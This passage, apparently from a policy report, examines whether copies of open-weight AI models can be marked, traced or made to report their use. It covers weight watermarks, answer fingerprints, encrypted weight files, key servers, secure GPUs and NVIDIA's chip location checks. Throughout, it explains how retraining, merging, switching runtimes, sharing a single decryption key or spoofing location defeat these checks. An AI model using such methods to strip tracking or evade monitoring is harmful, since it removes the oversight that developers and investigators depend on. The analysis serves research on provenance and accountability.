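Open weights meet the three assumptions more fully than songs did. Everyone who downloads the files can copy them, and the network for sharing them is a legal public website. File size has also mostly stopped limiting sharing. A 700-megabyte film took about 28 hours to download over the 56-kilobit modem that most people still used in 2002. Today, over a 100-megabit connection, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes about 22 hours, and one with eight billion weights takes about 11 minutes, roughly as long as a song took in 2002. The largest models are as awkward to share as films were then, and few people own the hardware to run them. But only one hosting company or skilled group needs to obtain such a model and offer it for others to use it.

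The reasons that kept most players paying are also weaker for models. Players who pirate a game lose updates, risk malware and usually break the law, while a user who picks a model without a reporting routine may lose nothing. Permissive licences generally allow people to alter a model and pass it on, and a plain weight file has no room for malicious code. The copy without the routine would often be more convenient, since it works offline. A developer could forbid removing the routine in its licence, and large companies would probably comply, but those companies would have disclosed their use if the developer had emailed to ask.

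Biddle and colleagues thought that tying a program to one machine was easier than protecting "passive content" such as music, because a program only has to resist alteration, while content also needs a secret that stays hidden on the customer's own machine. Weights are passive content. Denuvo works inside the game's program, which the player needs, so anyone who wants to remove it has to defeat it. Users can avoid a reporting routine that sits beside the weights by switching runtimes, so the times in the table probably overstate how long one would last. They are more relevant to schemes that encrypt the weights, because someone has to defeat the protection to use a copy freely.

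Another difference is that when the bypass spread, 2K could send a new check to games already on people's PCs. A model developer cannot update weights that people have already downloaded, so a model keeps whatever protection it had when it was released.

Volckmann's loss formula can give a rough estimate of how much use a count of copies would miss. Let d now be the share of users who switch to an unreported copy once one exists, and R the share of the model's total use still to come at that moment. The share of use that the developer misses is again d × R. For a game that was cracked after six weeks, R was about 26%. Suppose instead that people use a model evenly over two years. After six weeks R is still 94%, so the developer would miss about 19% of all use if one user in five switched, and about 75% if four in five did. The even usage is an invented assumption, and interest in many models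 drops much sooner. But a delay of a few weeks, which is worth a lot to a game publisher, would protect only a small part of the record unless nearly all of a model's use came at the start.

A short delay could be more useful if the purpose is to limit misuse of an unusually capable model. New open models appear constantly, and the best of them trail closed models by only months in cyber capabilities. Once a newer model without protection can do the same things, knowing who still runs the older one is less useful. A protection that held for six months might cover most of the period in which the model made a difference, and defenders could use that time to fix the flaws it was good at finding. This is the best argument for a temporary measure, and it resembles Ismail's description of copy protection for games. It depends on other developers not releasing something equally capable in the meantime,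 and on the protection lasting six months, as Denuvo did on Rise of the Tomb Raider, rather than five days.

The argument does not apply to older copies. A model that can write convincing fraudulent letters will still be able to do so in five years, and an investigator who finds one then will get no help from a reporting routine that somebody removed in the first month. A mark in the weights would at least stay in the unprotected copy, if it survives later changes to the model.

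## Can a mark inside the weights identify a copy, and does it last?

A mark in the weights needs no code to run and no connection to a server, so it can stay in a copy after somebody has discarded everything else that came with the model. The mark doesn't send any message, so an investigator has to obtain the copy, or at least get answers from it, and check for the mark using a secret that the developer has kept. An investigator who has the weight file can calculate the mark from the numbers, while one who can only use a running model, such as a chatbot on a website, has to recognise the model from what it writes.

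Researchers usually call a deliberately embedded signal a watermark and any trait that identifies a model a fingerprint. The terms overlap, because a developer can use a watermark as a fingerprint.

### Reading a mark from the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, published what they believed to be the first method for hiding a watermark in a neural network. They worked with a small network that sorts pictures into ten categories, and hid a message of 256 bits (zeros and ones) in one of its layers. Reading the message takes three steps:

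1. Average the layer's filters, the small blocks of weights that the network slides across a picture. This gives a list of 576 numbers, w.
2. Take the secret key, X, a table of random numbers with 256 rows, one for each bit, and 576 columns.
3. For each row, multiply every number by the matching number in w and add up the results. If the total is zero or more, the bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

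In symbols, bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and bⱼ = 0 otherwise. For example, with only three weights, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and a key row of −0.5, 0.8 and 1.2, the total is −0.10 − 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.30, so the bit is 1.

Any network gives some message under this procedure, so the developer has to make the weights give the chosen one. When Uchida and colleagues did this by changing the weights of a finished network, its error rate on test pictures rose from 8.04% to 10.57%. They had more success putting the message in during training. A network learns by reducing a measure of its mistakes, E₀, and they had it reduce E₀ + λE_R instead. The added penalty is

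E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)],

where yⱼ is the total for row j, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is large when a total has the wrong sign and small when it is safely on the right side of zero. The constant λ, which they set to 0.01, keeps the message from interfering much with the main task. A large network has many sets of weights that work about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards one that also holds the message. The marked network had an error rate of 7.97%, no worse than the unmarked one.

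Later changes to the model may flip some of the bits, so an investigator needs to know how many matches are enough. In an unrelated model, each of the 256 bits should match about half the time, like a coin toss, so the expected number of matches is 128, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A result of 200 matches is nine standard deviations above that, and the odds of it happening by chance are below one in 10^18. With that threshold, an investigator could test all 2.14 million models that were public on Hugging Face in October 2025 with practically no chance of a false match. Even 180 matches would happen by chance less than once in ten billion tests.

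The coin-toss assumption is reasonable. When Uchida and colleagues read an unmarked network with their key, 53.1% of the bits were wrong, leaving about 120 matches. But the developer must also have fixed the key and the message before seeing the suspect model, because someone choosing a key afterwards could find one that gave the desired message. In a dispute, the developer would probably need to prove the date, for instance by having deposited the key with a third party before release.

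### Recognising a model from its answers

A developer usually cannot inspect the weights behind somebody else's website, but it can send the model questions like any other customer. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic form of such a fingerprint as a secret question paired with an answer that only the developer's model should give. Some researchers search a finished model for pairs that already exist, which leaves its weights and quality unchanged. Others train the pairs into the model. For example, a developer might teach a model to answer a question about the keeper of an imaginary lighthouse with "seventeen geese".

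A few such answers are strong evidence. If an unrelated model would give the expected answer to one question in a thousand, its chance of getting at least five out of ten right is about one in four trillion. The questions are hard to keep secret, however, because the operator of a suspect service can see what customers type. A developer therefore needs many of them, and Nasery and colleagues note that training in a large number can reduce a model's quality.

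Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, examined a statistical alternative that doesn't depend on any single answer. The developer chooses a subject or language, such as French, and trains the model to favour certain tokens (words or pieces of words) whenever it writes in that language. A secret key decides at each step which tokens are "green", and green tokens make up a fixed share γ of the vocabulary. In L tokens of ordinary text, about γL should be green by chance. If the detector finds N green tokens, it calculates

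z = (N − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the text exceeds chance.

Someone who can question a model can combine evidence from many answers. Suppose that γ is 25% and that the model, after various alterations, chooses green tokens only 27% of the time. For one answer of 200 tokens, the expected z is about 0.65, which is too low to count as evidence. For a hundred such answers combined, it is about 6.5. Hwang and colleagues remove repeated phrases before counting, because a phrase repeated in ten answers is not ten independent pieces of evidence.

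They also found damage that earlier tests had missed. When they recreated a published French fingerprint in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the model's accuracy on French test questions fell only from 64% to 61%. But when it continued 500 story prompts in French, the average quality score given by a language model fell from 7.76 to 3.73. The perplexity of the stories, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, rose from 4.63 to 28.27. A weaker signal did less damage, but the version that still passed the detection test more than doubled the perplexity. Hwang and colleagues got better results by favouring green tokens only where the original model already gave them nearly as high a probability as its first choice. Any remaining loss of quality would still affect ordinary French-speaking users.

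### One file for everyone

A 256-bit message could give each of about 10^77 copies its own serial number. But a mark in an ordinary open release identifies only the model, because everyone downloads the same file. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues note in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) that developers of open models generally release "only a single fixed model".

To tell copies apart, the developer has to give each recipient a slightly different file. Uchida and colleagues suggested this in 2017, but their method would have required extra training for every recipient. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) presents a way to avoid that training for models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. One such model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, uses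 only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token.

The developer gives every licensee a code such as 31020501, with one of six values in each position. For each combination of position and value, the developer trains a small set of changes to the weights, called an adapter. The 48 adapters for an eight-position code are enough for about 1.7 million codes. The developer makes each copy by adding to the weights the eight adapters that match the licensee's code, with no further training. The adapters have almost no effect in normal use. When a prompt begins with a secret phrase, they shift the routing towards particular experts, and the developer reads the code from the experts chosen. Without access to the weights, the developer can look for the same shift in the model's next-token probabilities.

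Liu and colleagues tested five models. They identified the licensee with up to 100% accuracy from the weights, and with at least 98.8% accuracy from output probabilities alone. At 98.8%, about one attempt in 80 would fail, which may be why they treat the check on the weights as the main evidence and suggest that the developer could obtain a suspect's weights through a court order. The codes are designed to let the developer identify a culprit even when a limited number of licensees have blended their copies.

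The scheme suits a company that licenses its weights to known customers. It assumes that the original, unmarked weights stay secret, so it could not help with a model the developer has already published. For a gated release, a developer could in principle mark each account's copy. But the hosting platform would then have to supply a different file to each person, and users could no longer check that their file matches everyone else's, a common safeguard against tampering.

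The mark would also identify only the first recipient. If one account holder posted the file publicly, every later copy would carry that person's code, much as a million PCs in China once shared a Windows key issued to an American university. The developer would know whose copy had leaked, but not who was running the model. If someone had stolen the file, the code would still identify the account holder it was stolen from.

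### Somebody has to find the copy first

In 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. According to Nasery and colleagues, it was a private model that a company had shared with selected customers before release. Liu and colleagues quote the company, Mistral, blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers". Per-licensee marks are meant to trace this kind of leak to one customer on a known list. But a mark would not have been needed to find the file, since the leaker had put it on the largest public library of models.

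The other case involved Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. It was derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and its makers had not given proper credit. Members of the public compared the two models' answers, and the makers eventually withdrew Llama3-V. Comparing answers achieved what a licensor would want, without any message from a running copy. It worked because the makers had announced the model and let people try it. If they had used it only inside a company, outsiders would have had no way to test it and no reason to suspect it.

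Meta first released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within days it was on BitTorrent. A different mark in each researcher's copy might have let Meta identify whose copy leaked, and the risk of being identified might have made that person more careful. But the marks would not have let Meta track where the file went next.

A mark can therefore help identify the origin of a copy that somebody has already noticed. It could also help a platform that checked every upload, since it would show a derivative's origin even if the uploader didn't name the parent model. In both cases the mark has to last through the changes people make to models.

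### What ordinary changes do to a mark

The 2017 watermark held up well under the changes Uchida and colleagues tried. They trained the marked network a second time without the penalty, either on the same pictures or on a different collection, and read all 256 bits correctly in both cases. They also tried pruning, which compresses a network by setting its smallest weights to zero. No bits were wrong with 65% of the layer's weights set to zero, and two were wrong with 80%.

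These results come from a small picture classifier. Most recent tests on language models concern a harder task, detecting the mark from the text the model writes. Gloaguen and colleagues put several such marks into Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, and altered it in ways that users commonly do. After each change, they generated 100 texts of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of texts in which the detector found the mark, with the detector set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. KGW-D trains the model to favour green tokens in everything it writes. GaussMark adds a small amount of secret random noise to some weights.

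| Change to the model | KGW-D | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Weights stored at 4 bits each | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Half of the weights removed | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Retrained on maths problems, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Retrained on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Retrained on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Compression hardly weakens the mark, which helps developers because many people run compressed copies. Compression methods are designed to keep the model's behaviour as close as possible to the original, so they keep the mark as well. Merging and retraining weaken it much more. When the merged model consisted almost entirely of the unmarked original, detection fell to 4% for KGW-D and 10% for GaussMark, close to the false alarm rates. Each test used only 100 texts, so differences of a few points mean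 little, but the overall pattern is clear.

The retraining figures in the table are for full training, which changes every weight. Many users instead choose LoRA, a lighter method that makes a smaller, more restricted change. After 2,500 steps of LoRA training on maths problems, 99% of the general texts from the KGW-D model still had a detectable mark.

The low detection rates matter less to someone who can question the model repeatedly. Suppose the detector flags 22% of texts from a heavily retrained copy. That rate is nearly useless for judging a single paragraph found online, but in 100 texts from one suspect model, an investigator would expect 22 flags, compared with about 5 from an unmarked model. The difference is nearly eight times the unmarked model's standard deviation of 2.2. This calculation assumes that the 5% false-alarm rate also holds for unmarked models similar to the suspect,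 which an investigator would have to check. The result supports Hwang and colleagues' point that identifying a model needs a much weaker signal than identifying a text.

Retraining weakens a mark most in the subject that the new training covers. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) retrained a marked version of Llama 3.1 8B on specialised material such as German or maths. Detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% in the specialist subject, but only to between 28% and 40% elsewhere. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because they come from a stricter detector, which wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports a similar effect after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. The mark can stay strong in general text but weaken in answers to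 instructions, which are what most people see of a chatbot. An investigator would therefore do best to ask about something far from the product's purpose, if the product allows it.

### Making marks last longer

Some researchers have tried starting with a stronger signal. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, built on GaussMark, which Block had helped to design. Its detector calculates

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖),

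where ξ is the secret noise, σ is its typical size and g is the direction in which the original weights would have to change to make the text more likely. The number is high when the text leans in the direction of the noise. For text that has nothing to do with the key, ψ follows a bell curve around zero and exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues trained the marked model further, rewarding text with a high ψ and penalising text that strayed from good writing. In Llama 2 7B, detection in single texts rose from 71% with GaussMark to 98%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The perplexity of the model's writing was 6.75, compared with 6.55 without a mark. After 1,500 steps of LoRA training on web text, the model still had a substantial share of its detectable mark, more than GaussMark or KGW-D. The signal faded about as fast as theirs, so the improvement came from starting higher. Zhao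 and colleagues did not report a test with full retraining, which did the most damage in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments.

Zhao and colleagues also trained an unmarked model to imitate a marked one of the same design, and most of the mark's detectability passed to the imitator. This matters for licences that also cover such imitators, like the earlier Gemma terms, because a check that compares weights could miss them. But the researchers gave the imitator the marked model's full probabilities for each token, and a company that copies a rival's model from its published answers alone would have less to learn from.

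Scharff and colleagues tried to make marks survive merging, a common practice: people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. In their tests, detection of GaussMark fell from about 89% to 34% after an equal merge with the unmarked original. To counter this, at each training step they blend the model with its unmarked original in a random proportion, θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀, and adjust the model so that the blend has the mark. Before any merging, the resulting mark was about as easy to detect as the standard version (98.0% and 98.7%). After one common type of merge, detection was 25 percentage points higher on average than with the standard version, and up to 51 points higher.

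The test with an unmarked original is also harsher than most real merges, since people usually combine models from one family. If the developer marked the base model, all the parents will have some of the mark. Scharff and colleagues merged two retrained versions of their marked model, each of which had lost much of its signal, and the result was easier to detect than either parent. They tested only two small models, with three billion and eight billion weights, and chains of two or three merges. Many derivatives on Hugging Face are further removed from their source.

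Training on more marked text also seems to help the mark survive retraining. Using a model based on the old and very small GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues increased the marked training text from about 40 million tokens, the standard amount, to 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of retraining on web text, the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was about 60%, compared with 47% for the standard amount. After retraining on maths, it was 81% to 91%, compared with 48%. They caution that the approach would be expensive for a large model and that the mark still fades with prolonged retraining.

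### Can a mark be impossible to remove?

People make the changes discussed so far for reasons other than removing a fingerprint. When Nasery and colleagues deliberately tried to remove the fingerprints of ten published schemes, 94% to 100% of verification checks failed for nine schemes and 65% failed for the tenth.

Each of those schemes had particular weaknesses, so a better one might do well. Theorists have therefore asked whether any mark could be unremovable in principle. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2001) showed that, for ordinary software, watermarks that leave a program's results exactly unchanged cannot be secure if a certain kind of obfuscator exists. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that its code is unintelligible but its results stay the same. This kind hides the code so well that nobody can tell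 which of two equivalent programs of the same size it started from. A program and its watermarked version are equivalent, so after the rewriting no detector could tell them apart.

In 2001 nobody knew whether such obfuscators were possible. Cryptographers have since constructed them from widely accepted assumptions, but the constructions are far too slow to use on a language model. The result also does not cover marks that slightly change the program's behaviour. Any mark that an investigator can read from a model's answers is of this kind, because the marked model must answer differently from the unmarked one in some way.

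*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a mark in the weights can be robust. The scheme adds a small random number to each token's bias, a setting in the model's last layer that makes the token slightly more or less likely. The developer keeps these numbers as the key. To check a file, the developer subtracts the original biases from the file's biases and tests whether the differences correlate with the key. The developer can also check a text of about 300 tokens by adding up the key's numbers for each distinct token in it.

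The proof relies on the fact that removing the mark takes a much larger change to the biases than adding it. With n tokens in the vocabulary, adding the mark moves the biases a distance proportional to √n. Someone who wants to remove it without knowing the original biases has to move them at least a distance proportional to n/√(log n), which is larger by a factor of nearly √n. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √n is about 224. The proof measures quality by how far the biases end up from the original ones, so a change that large ruins the model. When Christ and colleagues tested two of Meta's OPT models, the strongest alteration they tried reduced detection to 50% only after the text's quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

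The proof that the mark is "unremovable" assumes that an attacker's best guess at the original model is the marked model itself, with errors in every direction equally likely. This means the attacker has no better source of knowledge about good text. The version of the proof that covers detection from text also assumes that the attacker changes only the biases in the last layer. Christ and colleagues argue that wider changes would not help much, but they leave the proof to later work.

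Ordinary retraining breaks both assumptions, since it changes all the weights and brings in outside examples of good text. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the scheme, detection fell from 98% to 24% after 500 steps of full retraining on web text, but was still 93% after an equal merge with the original. They also note that leading open models have no biases in the last layer, so a developer would have to add a component that the model doesn't need. They conclude that the mark is not durable in current designs. The theorem is still correct, but it applies to people who know less and change less of the model than many ordinary users do.

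Christ and colleagues accept earlier work showing that a sufficiently capable opponent can remove any watermark from a language model. For example, someone able to train an equally good model doesn't need the marked one. Liu and colleagues similarly assume that a dishonest licensee cannot afford to train an equivalent model.

### What an imperfect mark is worth

The case for using marks anyway is that they make anonymous misuse harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe layering safeguards so that one may stop what another has missed. They include model identification among the tools for tracing harm after release, but warn that people can remove or forge marks on AI-generated content fairly easily. To get an untraceable copy of a marked model, someone has to know about the mark and then either remove it without spoiling the model or find a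 copy with the mark already removed. Many people won't bother, and some won't know the mark exists.

The first person to remove the mark does most of the work, however, because everyone else can use that clean copy. A misuser can also choose a model that never had a mark, and the documentation that Casper and colleagues reviewed mentions no marks. As long as comparable unmarked models are available, marking one developer's model does little to deter people who want anonymity.

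Marks are more useful against businesses that want to be seen to follow the rules. A company that runs a derivative under a new name has customers who can question it, and a court can order it to hand over its weights. If the mark is still there, the company has to explain where the model came from. A company that has removed the mark will find it hard to call the missing credit an oversight, which is how Cursor explained not crediting Kimi K2.5.

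## Could encryption, key servers or special chips make copies report?

A mark can identify a copy only after someone has found it. To learn about other copies, a developer would have to make users request something the model needs, and the usual proposal is a decryption key. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the encrypted file. Anyone can download it, but only someone with the key can turn it back into a working model, and whoever hands out the keys can record who asked for one.

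### An encrypted version of safetensors

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, December 2025) presents a file format of this kind. The format extends safetensors by encrypting the numbers but leaves the header readable, so existing software can still find each tensor. Each tensor has its own random key, and the file includes these keys in a form that only a master key can unlock.

The header also contains access rules and a digital signature, which shows whether anybody has altered it. A rule might demand a particular device, or proof of which software the device is running. Some rules apply on the user's machine and others on the key server. Loading a model works like this:

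1. The loading program reads the header. If the header mentions no keys, the program treats the file as ordinary safetensors.
2. If it does mention keys, the program checks the signature.
3. The program applies the local rules, which may involve collecting facts about the machine, such as a device identifier.
4. The header gives the location of the master key. If that is a key server, the program opens a secure connection and sends the header and the collected facts.
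5. The server checks the signature again, compares the facts with its own rules and, if they match, returns the master key.
6. The program unlocks the tensor keys and decrypts each tensor when the runtime first needs it. It keeps the result in memory, so it does this only once per tensor.

The fourth step produces the report a developer would want. The server records when someone loads the model and, if the rules require an identifier, on which machine. A machine identifier would improve on vLLM's usage reports, which use a new random identifier at every start. But the server records only when the model is loaded, not how much it is used. A company that loads the model once and runs it for three months makes one request, while a programmer who restarts it ten times a day makes about 900 in the same period. The format also accepts a master key stored on the user's own disk, and a copy opened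 that way doesn't contact any server.

Zhu and colleagues measured the overhead on six Qwen3 models, using two common runtimes. The table gives loading times in seconds for three of the models.

| Model | Transformers, plain | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, plain | vLLM, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 8 billion weights | 4.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 27.1 |
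| 32 billion weights | 21.2 | 107.7 | 7.6 | 111.9 |

They put the average slowdown in vLLM at about eight times, although their timings for the six models range from 6 to 20 times. These ratios probably overstate the slowdown a user would notice. The test machine stored its models on an ordinary hard disk, which would need about five minutes to read the largest one, so the plain files must have been in memory already. An extra minute and three-quarters is modest next to five minutes of reading. Most of the extra time goes on copying data in memory, which a better program could reduce. When they timed loading one large tensor, decryption took only about 14% of the total.

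Once loaded, the encrypted models generated text at almost the same speed as the unencrypted ones. The keys and rules added 178 kilobytes to the largest model, which is over 60 gigabytes. If loading time grows in proportion to size, a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each would take about half an hour to load in vLLM, compared with two minutes unencrypted. The delay would annoy a programmer who restarts the model often but would hardly matter for a server that runs for weeks.

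### What the format takes for granted

Zhu and colleagues assume an opponent who has the whole file but none of the keys. They also assume a trustworthy key server, and their paper does not cover how to protect that server or distribute the keys. They designed the format for models that owners do not want to publish, such as one a company has fine-tuned on medical or financial records. They list connecting the format to a working key server as future work, so nobody has yet shown the reporting step in operation.

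These assumptions are reasonable for a stolen file, and the thief gets nothing usable. They fit an open release badly because the developer wants strangers to have the key. Once a stranger's machine has completed the six steps, it holds a working model, and the paper guarantees nothing about what happens next. Everyone who downloads the same public file also needs the same master key. The key in these tests is 32 bytes long, short enough to fit in a text message, so one recipient can open the file for everyone by passing it on. Biddle and colleagues called the same weakness in film discs "break once, break everywhere".

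Encryption alone would therefore get reports mainly from people willing to send them. A stricter scheme has to keep users from ever holding a complete model that can run on its own. Researchers have tried to do this by requiring new permission for every answer, and by running the model inside a part of the chip that the machine's owner cannot read.

### A permission for every answer

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) pursues the first of these ideas. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal, meaning that anybody can download the model and run it locally, the owner can charge for its use, and the model works well only with the owner's agreement. The project began as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency technology.

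In the ideal version, the user's computer calculates a short code, h(x), from the prompt x and sends it to the owner. The code can be one that does not reveal the prompt. If the owner agrees, it returns a permission, pₓ, made with a secret key and valid for that prompt only. The user then gives the model both the prompt and the permission. Writing M for the original model, M′ for the protected one and d for the difference between two answers, Cheng and colleagues require that

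- with a valid permission, d(M′(x, pₓ), M(x)) ≤ ε₁, so the answer is nearly as good as the original's;
- with an invalid one, d(M′(x, p), M(x)) > ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁, so the answer is noticeably worse;
- the protected model takes at most 1 + ε₃ times as long to run.

The owner of such a model could count every answer from every copy without reading any prompts. This would come closer to a full record of use than any other proposal does.

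The hard part is attaching the check to the model. If the check is a separate step before the model runs, anyone who has the file can remove it, just as users can discard a reporting routine in the runtime. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the check so deeply into the model's arithmetic that removing it would cost as much as training a new model.

They prove three results about whether this is possible. No scheme can be perfectly secure against an opponent with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted answers. A scheme that is secure against realistic opponents does exist if somebody can apply a strong enough obfuscator to the model, but the known ones are far too slow. The remaining result concerns people who use permitted answers to train an imitation. Roughly

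N = C(D + log(1/δ))/ε²

answers are enough, where D measures how complicated the model is, ε is the error the imitator will tolerate, δ is the chance of failure and C is a constant. An imitator who wants half the error needs about four times as many answers. The formula assumes that the answers are a random sample, and without a value for C it gives no actual limit, but it does imply that an owner would have to ration permissions. A model that limits how many answers each person may have is a strange kind of open release.

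OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues have built, relies on detecting unreported use afterwards instead of requiring permission before each use. In *OML*, a set of slides about the work, Cheng (2025) explains that a company wanting to host the model signs a licence, receives the weights and promises to report every use. The owner has planted question-and-answer fingerprints in the model and can use them to test any public service it suspects of running an unreported copy. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security", because a company that cheats gets free use at first but is likely to be caught later. They put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier researchers had managed, with no measurable loss on standard tests.

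So the scheme gets its reports from a contract, and the fingerprints only help to enforce it. Cheng acknowledges that a host who uses the model privately will not be caught, that an owner cannot withdraw access from a host who already has the weights, and that the checks fail if the secret pairs leak. A determined host may also be able to remove the fingerprints, as Nasery and Contente, who both worked on OML, have shown for other schemes.

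### Running the model where its user cannot look

Secure hardware reserves part of a chip for code and data that other software, and even the machine's owner, are not meant to read or change. Intel's SGX is a well-known example for ordinary processors. Such a chip can also sign a statement about which code is running in the protected area, using a secret that its manufacturer built in, a process called remote attestation.

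A key server could require such a statement before releasing the key. The decrypted weights would then stay inside the protected area, where the developer could insist on a particular runtime, including one that sends reports. This would remove most of the obstacles to reporting described so far, because the developer's chosen code would run, the chip would supply an identifier, and the user could not switch off reporting without losing the model. If the copy reported only when it started, the developer would still learn nothing about the months in between, unless the key expired and the copy had to ask again, as 2K's games now do every 14 days.

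The slowdown from secure hardware is probably tolerable on recent equipment. Most large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), and NVIDIA has offered a protected mode on its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation. Benchmarks have generally put the slowdown for language models below 10%, mostly from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU. Cheng's slides are out of date in saying that GPUs were not yet available with such protection, which would have limited secure hardware to ordinary processors that are too slow for large models.

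Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It needs no special chip, but Cheng estimates that it takes around a thousand times as much computing as normal. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, an eight-billion-weight model wrote about 22 tokens a second using the Transformers library. At a thousandth of that speed, a 300-token answer would take nearly four hours.

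The larger drawback of secure hardware is the trust it requires. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose secret is the basis for all verification, and the developer, whose software runs where the user cannot inspect it. The developer has to trust the manufacturer too. Both also depend on the design having no serious flaws, and researchers have published a series of flaws in SGX since 2018. Users also need a compatible machine, which rules out most of the laptops and gaming PCs on which people run smaller open models.

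In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called encryption of the weights and key management on the GPU conceptually promising, but wrote that they "have not yet been demonstrated at frontier model scale". This judgement has some credibility because Z.AI, which helped write it, would be an obvious customer. The largest model in the CryptoTensors tests has 32 billion weights, about a thirtieth as many as a trillion-weight model. A trillion-weight model also has to be spread over several GPUs, whose protected areas must then work together. The published tests suggest that speed would not be the main obstacle. The whole chain has yet to be demonstrated with a key server that many strangers' machines depend on every day.

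### Chips that report where they are

Some chips already send reports, for a different purpose. The United States restricts exports of advanced GPUs to China, and smugglers have tried to evade the rules. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a program for companies that run many GPUs. According to NVIDIA, software on each machine sends data to an online service, which keeps an inventory of the chips, monitors their health and uses attestation to confirm that they are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration. Attestation is available on two recent GPU generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes the tool as opt-in.

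Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, citing Reuters, explains that the software infers a chip's country from the attestation data and from the delay in its messages to NVIDIA's servers. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to travel to the chip and back, so a reply within three milliseconds means the chip is at most about 300 kilometres from the server. Timing replies to several servers narrows down the location.

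Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that chip location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres. The article also warns that well-resourced opponents could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

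On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA did not say when the requirement would start or how many chips it has sold, so it is unclear what share of them the tool covers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies GPU servers in Malaysia, told Martin he worried about yet another hurdle for honest customers, but said his company would adopt the tool if that helped them get approval for GPUs.

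NVIDIA can impose reporting on neoclouds because they will want more chips next year and NVIDIA can refuse to sell them. The developer of an open model has no such leverage after release, because it has already handed over everything it could have withheld.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further by requiring a way to verify where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three options in the draft: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and signals that a GPU sends when it comes online. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors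 the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." NVIDIA did not confirm this. In mid-November the Act was one of three chip security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, and Congress was still considering the Act at the end of the month.

Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect, which would be a form of activation for chips. NVIDIA rejected something similar in August 2025, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

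All these checks identify chips, not the models running on them. NVIDIA's description of Fleet Intelligence covers inventory, health and integrity, but not which model a chip is running. A GPU that correctly reports its location as a data centre in Singapore could be running Kimi, a stripped derivative of Llama or weather forecasting software. The location check also can't show who is using the chip, which is a serious gap when neoclouds rent to customers in other countries. Copying a model onto a hundred desktop PCs adds nothing to the record.

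The checks could matter indirectly. If attestation became routine at companies that rent out GPUs, many of the machines that host large open models would already have part of what a key server needs. But a developer would still have to encrypt its model and refuse to let it run anywhere else.

### Permission or openness

That refusal is the central difficulty, which can be written as a short argument:

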